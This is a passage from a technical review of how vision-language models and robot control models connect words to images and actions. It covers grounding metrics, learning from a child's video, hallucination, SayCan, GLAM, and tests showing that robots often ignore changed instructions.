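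Leaving the two models unchanged hurt performance surprisingly little. A comparison system that also adjusted the encoder and added trainable parts to GPT-J answered 41.5% of questions about pictures correctly after four worked examples, compared with 40.3% for the linear layer with CLIP. The comparison system did worse on captions. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also adds linear layers that map text into the image model's space.

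The now-standard method comes from LLaVA, a 2023 model that connects a trained image encoder to a language model through a projector, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026). LLaVA's projector has two layers. Systems of this type usually train on questions about pictures and update the language model as well (Singh, He and Linzen, *A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

That update matters under the information-plus-selection standard. If training adjusts a language model to answer "What colour is the bus?" correctly, and the reference answers are accurate, the model can acquire states whose function is to carry information about the bus's colour.

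A projector is practical because it reuses two expensive models and needs relatively little training. Its main weakness is that the language model depends on the encoder, since no projector can restore details the encoder discards, such as the angle of the dog's head.

### Joint training and labelled regions

Some developers train one network on both text and images. Chameleon, for example, converts pictures into tokens that share a vocabulary with its word tokens. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use the same language model to interpret pictures and to generate them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs with models that received vision later. In joint training, pictures can influence how the network represents words while those representations are still forming. But joint training is more expensive,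 because a developer cannot simply reuse a finished language model.

Adding pictures can also damage a model's command of language. Lin and colleagues trained small models on captioned pictures and tested their text components before and after. Text scores fell by about 10–14% in the LLaVA design. They stayed within about 2% of their original level in a CLIP-like design that alternated between matching captions to pictures, training on text alone and training on pictures alone. It seems wise to keep ordinary text in the training, whichever design a developer chooses.

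A caption such as "a dog on a sofa" doesn't show which part of the image is the dog. Word-to-region supervision removes the ambiguity by giving the model a box or outline for each phrase. *ExpVG* (2025) found that, for the same amount of training, region data alone taught a model to locate things better than a mix of region data and general questions about pictures, even though the region examples had to be repeated to reach that amount.

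Marking regions takes a lot of human work, and many words have no regions. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) combined four datasets with 563,000 marked regions and compared their labels with a training text of about 10 million words. Only about 10% of the different words in the text appeared in a label, but these were common words that made up 85% of the running text. Verbs, abstract words and expressions of time had little visual support.

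A matching model is enough for searching or sorting pictures. A system that must answer questions needs something like a projector, and region data is likely to help one that must point to objects or pick them up. Joint training is worthwhile mainly if pictures improve how the model handles words in general, which is uncertain.

### Measuring what a scene adds to a word

A vision-language model may produce the right word because of the picture or because the word was likely anyway. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, devised a way to tell these cases apart. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults and children talking, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had two tokens with different index numbers, a scene token for the notes and a speech token for the dialogue, so a model could learn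 that the two tokens for "book" were related only from how people used them.

In the test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model should now give the speech token "book" a higher probability than it would if the note had mentioned a toy. The grounding information gain measures the difference in surprisal:

G(v) = average of [s(v | c, u) − s(v | c, v′)], where s = −ln p.

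Here v is the spoken word, v′ is the scene token for the same word, u is the scene token for a different word, and c is the rest of the context. Wu and colleagues tested 100 common nouns. For each noun, they averaged over 10 contexts and the 99 mismatched scene words.

Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after the matching scene and 0.05 after a mismatched one. The surprisals are 1.61 and 3.00, so the gain is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This equals ln 4, because the matching scene made the word four times as probable. A gain of zero would mean the model predicted "book" equally well after either scene.

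The gain grew steadily during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer type of network that processes text in sequence. It hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older type. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has received into a running summary and cannot look up an earlier item by its content.

They also checked whether the gain just reflected how often the two tokens for a word appeared near each other. Early in training, these co-occurrence counts predicted fairly well which words had the largest gains. The relation then weakened while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence cannot fully explain the effect. This seems right in a narrow sense, but the counts would also stop predicting the gain if the models had learned common words early and rarer ones later, all from co-occurrence. The result shows that the final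 gain is not proportional to the counts, but it does not show that the models learned in some other way.

Switching off parts of the model provided stronger evidence. Attention heads are components of transformer layers that move information from one position in the text to another. Wu and colleagues defined aggregate heads as those where at least 30% of the measured influence ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. A 12-layer model had about seven such heads late in training, mostly around layers 7 and 8. With the model intact, the average surprisal of the right word was 4.77. Switching off the aggregate heads raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 4.76. In nats, the rise of 0.85 means the right word became less than half as probable.

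The scene tokens in this experiment are themselves text. A person watched the child and wrote "book" in the notes, so the model learned to connect two vocabularies without any input from an actual book. Wu and colleagues accept that this can be described as binding symbols to each other, and they repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. DINOv2, trained on pictures without captions, supplied the scene vectors. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object in question.

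The gain appeared again but was smaller. Late in training, switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The model was therefore using the part of the picture that showed the object. Wu and colleagues also found heads with this pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized model, but no one has yet removed them systematically at that scale.

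### Learning from a child's video

Internet captions are an unusual source for learning what words refer to, because people write them to go with pictures, while the speech infants overhear is often about something other than what they are looking at. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model could learn from more realistic material. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking hours, from a head-mounted camera the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

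Their model, CVCL, learned by matching, as CLIP does. Frames and utterances from the same moment counted as pairs. The image encoder had previously learned only from the same child's video, without labels. In the test, the model received a word such as "ball" and four frames, and had to choose the one that showed a ball. Guessing gives 25%. Across 22 common words, the results were:

| Model | Correct |
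|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% |
| CVCL trained with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% |
| CVCL with an image encoder that had learned nothing | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs | 66.7% |
| Classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |

The shuffled version shows that learning depended on the timing of the speech. Using the classifier, Vong and colleagues estimate that one explicitly labelled frame taught a model as much as at least seven natural utterances.

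CVCL did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background. Over 64 words it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Some of CVCL's mistakes show the limits of learning by association. The child's family mostly said "hand" when the child was playing in sand, so CVCL connected "hand" with sand. Someone pointing at the hand would have corrected this, but the model received only still frames and transcripts. It also benefited from the child's choices about what to turn towards and pick up.

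The result might have been a fluke, since the data came from one child. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from that child and two others. A model trained on different videos from the original child scored 57.1% on the same 22 words, so the model had not just memorised particular scenes. Training on all the child's videos gave 63.2%, only slightly more than before despite about 3.5 times as much data. On a larger set of 41 words, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. In the videos from the child whose model scored lowest, the parents often discussed things that the camera did not show.

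The largest test so far is less encouraging. Lin and colleagues trained models on 863 hours of video from many infants and tested them on words and simple sentences using two-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. A CLIP-like model averaged 53.6% and a LLaVA-like model 50.5%. The same designs reached 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar amount of captioned pictures.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to how rarely speech matches what an infant can see. They measured how much better real pairs of words and images fit together than shuffled pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned pictures scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and infant video 0.01. The CLIP-like model's score fell only from 66.5% to 61.2% when they deliberately mismatched three-quarters of the captions, and dropped to chance when they mismatched all of them. A model can therefore learn from mostly mismatched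 data, but infant video seems to contain too few moments when the words match what is in view.

Differences in the tests help reconcile these findings. Vong and colleagues mainly tested frequent words on frames from the child's own surroundings, whereas Lin and colleagues included rare words, grammar and unfamiliar styles of picture. CVCL was also not far above chance on unfamiliar photographs. The earlier result shows that some common words can be learned from one child's experience by association alone, but not that children learn them that way. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) notes Bowers's objection that the differences between training a network and raising a child rule out any conclusions about cognition.

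Some researchers select data in which the words are more likely to match the images. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) keeps 138 of 478 hours of children's video, partly by using an existing model to discard clips that do not match the speech. This is sensible engineering, but it relies on far more information about which words fit which scenes than an infant has.

### Visual hallucination and other failures

A vision-language model hallucinates visually when it describes something that isn't in the picture. One cause is that the language model continues a plausible description regardless of the picture, which Merullo and colleagues call runoff. A model that recognises a beach may mention someone building a sandcastle, because the two often occur together in text. If the picture happens to show a sandcastle, the model will seem to have drawn more from the picture than it did.

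Wu and colleagues' painted-over photographs suggest a way to test this, which is to remove the sandcastle from the picture and measure the surprisal of "sandcastle" again. If the surprisal hardly changes, the word came from patterns in language. Earlier studies they cite traced many hallucinations to misdirected attention in a model's middle layers, where Wu and colleagues found the aggregate heads. They propose monitoring those heads to detect unreliable answers before the model produces them.

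A related failure is answering a question without using the picture at all. Merullo and colleagues measured how far this gets a model by giving GPT-J questions about pictures that it did not receive:

| Input to GPT-J | No worked examples | Four worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| Question and picture, through CLIP | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| Question and picture, through BEIT | 24.9% | 31.7% |

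With four examples, adding the picture through CLIP raised the score by only about three points, and adding it through BEIT lowered the score. A score of 40% would look like evidence that the model used the picture to anyone who did not know that guessing from the question alone gives 37%. Newer benchmarks therefore include such controls. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a test of vision-language models in Polish, has one control that removes only the picture. Another removes only the question, because the answer options alone can reveal the answer.

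More recent models still handle text better than pictures in some cases. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Qwen-3 models did better on mathematics problems presented as text alone than on the same problems presented as images or as both together.

Fine spatial detail is another weak point. Singh and colleagues asked models to count the rectangles and trapeziums in simple line drawings, and gave credit only if both counts were right. LLaVA succeeded on 6% of the drawings. The newer Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral did far better, so this failure is not inherent in the projector design.

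Performance also depends on the kind of picture and question. Lin and colleagues report that Google's Gemma 4 scored 92.1% on recognising nouns and adjectives in pictures but 75.5% on sentences that tested grammatical constructions, where guessing would score 50%. An older version of LLaVA scored 96.8% on the sentences, so newer models are not better at everything. They also cite WearVQA, a 2026 benchmark on which models correctly answered 24–52% of questions about pictures from wearable cameras. These pictures are often cluttered or badly framed, unlike most captioned photographs. A developer who plans to use a model in a home should therefore test it on pictures taken there.

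### Whether pictures improve a model's use of words

A person who has watched hummingbirds knows that they are small and can say so when none are in view. If pictures improve a model's grasp of words in a similar way, a vision-language model should beat its text-only counterpart on questions without pictures.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, found little sign that adding vision improves a language model's knowledge of the senses. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as which fruit has the roughest skin or which way the opening of a "7" faces after a rotation. They then compared four text-only models with versions that had vision added. Vision raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points. In the largest pair, based on Qwen2-72B, the score rose from 62.3% to 63.9%, while people scored 86%.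 Most models did worse on the visual questions than on those about the other senses, even though vision was the sense added in training.

More training on pictures does not seem to change this. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) concentrates training on examples where the image contributes information. This method improved how LLaVA-1.5 used pictures, but the model's score on a text test of general knowledge barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.4%.

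Standard language tests may not show the benefit because they mostly test grammar. Bylinina trained small models on text as usual, but words that labelled regions of pictures started with vectors derived from those regions. Grammar scores did not improve, but in all nine versions of the experiment the models got better at recognising which properties belong to which objects, by 1.3 points on average. On a test with pairs like "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", the advantage was between two and three points and lasted to the end of training.

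It is less clear that the models learned about those particular objects from the pictures. The words with visual starting vectors were also the most frequent. Once Bylinina allowed for frequency, noun pairs with such vectors had improved about as much as those without. The benefit could have spread from some words to others, or the vectors could have helped training more generally.

Pictures can also change how a model groups words without making the model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) reports that adding vision makes text encoders better at clustering words by meaning and speech encoders worse. The paper suggests that current methods of adding vision sharpen distinctions of meaning only where a model already has them.

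The shape-counting experiment gives a cleaner test of whether a model can visualise. Singh and colleagues replaced each drawing with the computer code that draws it, a shuffled list of lines with their coordinates. Anyone who sketched the lines would find the shapes easy to count. Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral counted the shapes well from the drawings, but from the code alone they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. Probes also found no more visual structure in their internal vectors than in those of the text-only models.

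Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that models with vision do use something visual when they process text. For each model they computed the average vector for text and the average vector for pictures, and took the direction from one to the other. They then removed that direction from the model's internal vectors while it answered questions in text:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v,

where h is the internal vector, v is the direction with length 1, and α = 1 removes it completely. In Chameleon, accuracy on following directions around a grid fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Nine of the ten models they tested showed a similar pattern with this method, and the tenth did so when they calculated the direction differently.

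Zhang and colleagues argue that training on pictures created this dependence in Chameleon, because removing the same direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered its score by only 2 points. That comparison is weak unless the two models use the same internal coordinates. In the Qwen models, the text-only versions already showed the effect, and training on pictures strengthened it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Removing the direction shows that a model relies on it for spatial problems, but not that the model solves them better than it would have without training on pictures. However, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision-language models beat their text-only counterparts on spatial questions posed in text, so the benefit probably varies with the task and the model.

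Singh and colleagues also showed that different training can help. They gave one copy of Qwen 2.5 VL both the code and the drawing, and trained a second copy, which received only the code, to reproduce the first copy's internal vectors. This training never included the counting task or its answers. The second copy then counted shapes from code substantially better than before, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. This was one artificial task with perfectly matched pictures and text, but it suggests that vision-language models gain little on text because answering questions about pictures never requires them to represent a picture they haven't been given.

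## Connecting words to actions in simulations and robots

When a vision-language model calls a cup a bowl, the error has no further effect unless somebody points it out. A robot that confuses the two when asked for the cup will pick up the bowl, and its next camera image will show the cup still on the table, which a training procedure can use as evidence of the mistake. Acting also lets a system change what it sees next. CVCL, the model trained on one child's video, connected "hand" with sand because the two kept appearing together, and it could not look for hands elsewhere.

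Verbs may gain the most from being connected to actions. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) describes verb meanings as reflecting regularities in how agents act, including how they move, what they touch and what changes as a result. A photograph of a hand on a drawer handle fits both "push" and "pull", and only the movement of the drawer shows which word is right.

By the information-plus-selection standard, reference depends on whether the results of actions shape the internal states that represent the words' referents, and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Systems that connect language models to actions vary widely in how much those results shape these states.

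### Checking a language model's proposals

If someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice for a robot that cannot operate one. SayCan, a Google system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested in an office kitchen, restricts the model to a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan chooses the skill with the highest value of

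p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ),

where i is the instruction, ℓ is the skill's description and s is the current situation. The language model supplies the first number, the probability that this description is a useful next step. A separate network supplies the second, the probability that the robot would complete the skill (c) if it tried now. That network learned from attempts that earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it expects is the same as the probability of success.

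Here is an invented example for the spilled drink, at a moment when no sponge is in view:

| Skill | Useful | Would succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. With SayCan, it looks for one instead. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the list of completed steps and scores every skill again. Now that a sponge is in front of the robot, picking it up might get the highest score, 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

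Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen, using Google's language model PaLM. Raters judged 84% of the plans correct, compared with 67% when the system chose actions by the language model's score alone, and the robot successfully carried out 74% of the instructions. The feasibility score helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current state, such as a request to put a Coke on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. For these, it raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. It made no difference for instructions that spelled out what to do. About two-thirds of the remaining errors came from the language model, which sometimes stopped too early or mishandled requests like "a snack that isn't an apple".

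Pangu, a system proposed in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022), reverses the roles. A conventional program explores the environment and lists only steps that are possible there, and the language model scores them. Gu and colleagues tested it on questions about Freebase, a database with 45 million entries. For a question that mentions Java, the program starts at the entry for Java and lists every relation recorded there. The language model picks the most plausible one, the program looks up where it leads, and the search continues until adding steps no longer produces a higher-scoring plan. The database can therefore execute every plan, although a plan may still answer the wrong question. Even with BERT-base, a small and old model, Pangu set new records on standard tests. Gu and colleagues suggest using Pangu for robots too, but their experiments connect words only to database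 entries.

The results of actions do not change the language model's parameters in either system, although Gu and colleagues did train their smaller models on questions paired with correct plans. SayCan's feasibility network links the word "sponge" to sponges, but PaLM's own states are no more about sponges than before. SayCan as a whole can pass a small version of Harnad's test, since it finds and picks up things when asked. But its skills cover only 17 objects, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 words that Harnad thinks a learner must ground directly.

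### Reinforcement learning in a simulated world

A language model can be coupled more closely to an environment by training the model itself on whether its actions succeed or fail. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called GLAM in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They aim for what they call functional grounding, in which a model's internal processing matches an environment's behavior well enough to predict and control it.

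In one experiment, Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, controls a character in a simulated room. The model receives a goal and a description of what the character can see, both as text. Goals include going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door with the right key. The room also contains eight objects that are irrelevant to the goal. The model controls the character with six commands: "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle".

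At each step, GLAM adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each command's tokens, and converts these sums into probabilities for the commands. Suppose only three commands were available, with sums of −1 for "go forward", −2 for "turn left" and −3 for "turn right". The character would then go forward with a probability of 67%, turn left with 24% and turn right with 9%. The character gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Training makes commands more probable if they led to more reward than expected.

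Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, this training bases the reward on what happened in the room rather than on someone's opinion of the answer, and that difference matters for grounding. Each command also determines the next observation, so a model that confuses left with right ends up in the wrong part of the room.

The pretrained model succeeded on 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A copy of the network without most of its pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. The model had evidently learned much of what it needed from text, as Patel and Pavlick suspected when they proposed that a few examples might be enough to ground a text-only model.

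Carta and colleagues then changed the words without further training:

| Change | Success after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns not used in training, such as "tree" | Almost unaffected | |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | 13% lower than before the change | |
| Synonyms for commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 12% | 1% for the model before training |
| A new task, picking up one object and then another | 12% | 7% before training, 5% for random commands |
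| Everything in French, on the task of going to an object | 2% | 30% for random commands |

The first two results are weaker evidence than they look. The model can reach a "faze dax" just by matching the name in the goal with the same name in the description of the room, without knowing anything about the object. Its command of spatial language, such as how many steps away something is, carried over. The synonym test is more revealing, because a model that connected "go forward" with moving forward should have little trouble with "move ahead". Carta and colleagues attribute the 87% drop to overfitting on the exact wording of the commands.

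They also compared learning by trial and error with learning by imitation. On the task of going to an object, GLAM scored 82%, while a copy of Flan-T5 that imitated a program that always succeeded scored 73%. With invented names, the scores fell to 74% and 63%. But a copy that imitated GLAM's successes and failures scored about 70% on both versions. The margins of error were seven or eight points, so it is unclear whether learning by trial and error transfers better to new words, though it did perform better on the original task.

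GLAM's world consists of text, so the method cannot connect "key" to metal keys. But it can favour internal states that track where things are in the simulated room. It is a useful intermediate step because a simulation is inexpensive to run and can detect success without error. A follow-up, *SAC-GLAM* (2024), adds hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it reached.

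### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) made this possible with very little change to an existing vision-language model by turning movements into tokens. It divides the range of each kind of movement, such as left–right motion or rotation, into 256 steps and numbers them. If the gripper can move up to 10 cm either way, 0 means 10 cm to the left, 255 means 10 cm to the right and 191 means about 5 cm to the right. A short string of these numbers specifies a complete movement. The model learns to predict these tokens from an image and an instruction, just as it predicts words.

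Many newer models generate movements as continuous numbers instead. The π models from the company Physical Intelligence and the GR00T models from Nvidia combine a vision-language model with a smaller network, the action expert. It learns by a method called flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated movement x₁ and random noise x₀ and mixes them:

x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

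The action expert learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the difference between the movement and the noise, from their mixture, the image and the instruction. If a joint should move by 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the half-way mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted differences in a few steps to produce a movement.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, which has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert. The model plans 50 small movements at a time, one second's worth on most of the company's robots, and carries out at most half of them before planning again from new images.

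Its main innovation is in the prompts, which combine an instruction such as "peel vegetables" with the next step ("pick up the peeler") and labels for speed, quality and whether the robot made a mistake. These labels let the model learn from failures without learning to repeat them. If a robot drops a cup, for example, the training data labels that movement "mistake: true". When the model is in use, the prompt always specifies the highest quality and no mistakes. The training data also includes attempts by an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning on particular tasks, such as making espresso and folding laundry. The results of robots' actions therefore influence the model, though partly through people's labels.

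Google DeepMind uses one model to direct a robot and another to move it. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 generates reasoning steps before it acts, and that a second model directs it. The current version still divides the work this way. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that plans and talks with people, and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents the vision-language-action model, which can control an entire humanoid robot. In one demonstration, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on a bottom shelf. The announcement gives no success rates.

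Measured results are available for a simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Its randomized version varies the clutter, background, lighting, table height and wording. *CogACT2* (2026) compares models trained only on clean scenes with models trained on both versions:

| Model | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, randomized test | Mixed training, randomized test |
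|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 47.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 84.7% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.8% |

Fast-WAM went from almost total failure to 91.8% success when its training included varied scenes. A robot that scores well on familiar scenes can still fail when the table is different, so a high score on those scenes is poor evidence that it has connected the word "cup" with cups.

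General-purpose models can now control robots too. In *ManipScope* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 185 of 240 attempts at handling objects, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 58. Precise work is harder. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), all ten attempts to plug in a charger failed. Gemini 4 Argon's final angle was within 4 degrees of the target, which was close enough, but the plug was 15.94 cm away and the task allowed only 0.5 cm. Two other models had exactly the same position error, so the plug may never have moved, in which case its angle was acceptable from the start.

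### Predicting what an action will do

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Given an image of a cup near the edge of a table and a planned push, it should predict that the cup will end up on the floor. A robot can then choose between several actions by comparing their predicted results, without breaking anything by trying them out.

The best-known advocates of this approach are Yann LeCun, whose JEPA designs were discussed earlier, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs. They argue that text records too little about physical events for a model to learn how the world responds to actions. The usual reply is that predicting text already rewards a model for learning this. Othello-GPT is the clearest example, since it tracks how each move changes the board. But a list of Othello moves records the game completely, while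 people rarely write down where a cup stopped after someone pushed it. The reply is therefore convincing for the kinds of change that people describe, but much less so for distances and forces.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) makes a fairly direct comparison on RoboTwin 2.0 by building one robot model, JAM, on two foundations. JAM averaged 89.8% when built on a vision-language model from the Qwen family and 91.4% when built on Wan, a video generator that has learned how scenes change over time. Learning to generate video therefore gave at most a small advantage. This doesn't support the claim that text is enough, because the Qwen model had also learned from images and both versions then learned from robot demonstrations.

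Robot developers use world models in several ways. LingBot-VA learns to predict future video frames and actions together. Fast-WAM trains on video prediction but skips the prediction when it acts, which saves time. In π0.7, a separate image generator receives the current camera images and the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and draws what the cameras should show shortly afterwards. The main model then works out the movements that lead from the present scene to the pictured one. According to Ai and colleagues, these pictures helped with unusual requests like "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". The picture of the robot picking up the spoon then forms part of the connection between the words and the spoon. This ability is narrower than predicting the result of any action, including a clumsy one, because the generator draws only what success would look like.

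*Physical Words* (2026) defines 16 action words and pairs each with an internal state that represents the change the robot should see or feel next. The robot can easily check whether this prediction is wrong by comparing it with what its sensors register.

### Changing the instruction but not the scene

A robot that completes its training tasks may have connected words to things, or it may have memorised what to do in each scene. Researchers can test which is true by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction.

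Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test on four models. Each scene contained several objects within the robot's reach. In training, the instruction for a scene had always named the same one. The test instruction named another, and the researchers recorded which object the robot went for:

| Model | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
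|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Fast-WAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four models had succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation with the original instructions. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are trained to predict video as well as actions, so a world model did not prevent the failure.

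Other experiments had similar results. Robots in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing that a robot usually picked up, the robot still grasped at the spot where the dressing had been. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions had a 44.6% success rate across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them.

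Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested models without the instructions they had been trained with. On the LIBERO benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues also used in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, and π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%. But success fell to about 10% for both models on LIBERO-Goal, the part of the benchmark where all tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. These models can evidently learn to depend on instructions when they can't infer the task from the scenes in their training data.

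The familiar object itself seems to draw the robot away from the requested one. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the scene, the robot touched the requested object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%, averaged over three models. Objects absent from the models' robot training data were harder still. When asked for one of these, π0.5 touched it in 20.7% of attempts and the familiar object in 74.0%.

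### Whether the words get through

Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the vectors for the instruction's tokens in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. They conclude that the models encode the target but that this information does not control the robot's actions.

The probe result is limited evidence because the instruction names the object. A probe that reads "milk" from the vectors for "pick up the milk" shows that the vectors still carry the word, but not that the model has connected it with the carton on the table. When the researchers changed a request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce. This is only one example, but in it the model had not connected the word with the object.

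Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5 before and after fine-tuning on the benchmark. Its vectors for instructions grouped by the requested object before fine-tuning, but those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene afterwards. Fine-tuning on data that pairs each scene with one task is therefore a likely cause of the problem, although the comparison doesn't prove it.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested which changes to an instruction's wording matter most inside the same two models. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, swapped "left" with "right" and "up" with "down", named objects not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then copied internal vectors from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement.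 They used a fast approximation to cover every layer.

Reversing directions had the largest effect in the early layers. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym. A model that connected nouns with visible things should react strongly to a request for something that isn't there. The findings are more reliable for GR00T N1.7, where the approximation closely matched the full measurement (a correlation of 0.95), than for π0.5, where it hardly matched (0.09).

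A large effect also doesn't show that the model understood the reversal. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they know that replacing "left" with "right" changed the movement, but not that the robot would have gone right. A stricter test would swap the words' meanings, much as Patel and Pavlick did by rotating the colours. Researchers could tell a robot that "left" means right for the rest of the session, then check whether it follows the new meaning in tasks it hasn't practised with that meaning, which a robot that had memorised a movement for each sentence would fail to do.

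### Making robots follow instructions

Fang and colleagues propose a partial remedy that requires no new demonstrations. At each step, the robot computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω sets the strength. Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one on the right. Without an instruction, the gripper would move 5 cm to the left, and with one it would move 3 cm to the left. The instruction pulled it 2 cm in the right direction, which was not enough. With ω = 3, the pull becomes 6 cm, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the right.

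For π0.5, the best version of this method raised the share of attempts in which the robot touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and the success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. The robot still touched the familiar object in about half of its attempts. The method can only amplify whatever influence the words already have, so it cannot help when they have none.

More varied training seems to help robots follow instructions. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on requests that contradict its training data, in which robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It also followed sequences of three to six instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Unlike the models in the failed swap tests, π0.7 had no fine-tuning for the test tasks, and its training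 covered many tasks and robots with detailed descriptions of each step. Ai and colleagues changed the data, prompts and design together, so it is hard to say which mattered most for following instructions.

Some robot models are still sensitive to the exact wording of a request. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) addresses this by rewriting a person's request before the robot receives it, following 10 to 20 rules that a language model derived from trials in simulation. One rule is never to change "coke" to "cola" or "soda". This is a sensible repair for a product, but the need for it is a sign of shallow grounding, because people who know what a coke is can fetch one whichever word they hear.

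### What robot data costs and what it does to language

Every robot demonstration takes time on a physical machine or work on a simulator, and even a large collection may contain very little language. The part of LIBERO that Wulff and Cangelosi used has 378 demonstrations and about 101,000 time steps, but only ten tasks. A model can do well on these tasks by learning ten scenes, without learning what any noun refers to.

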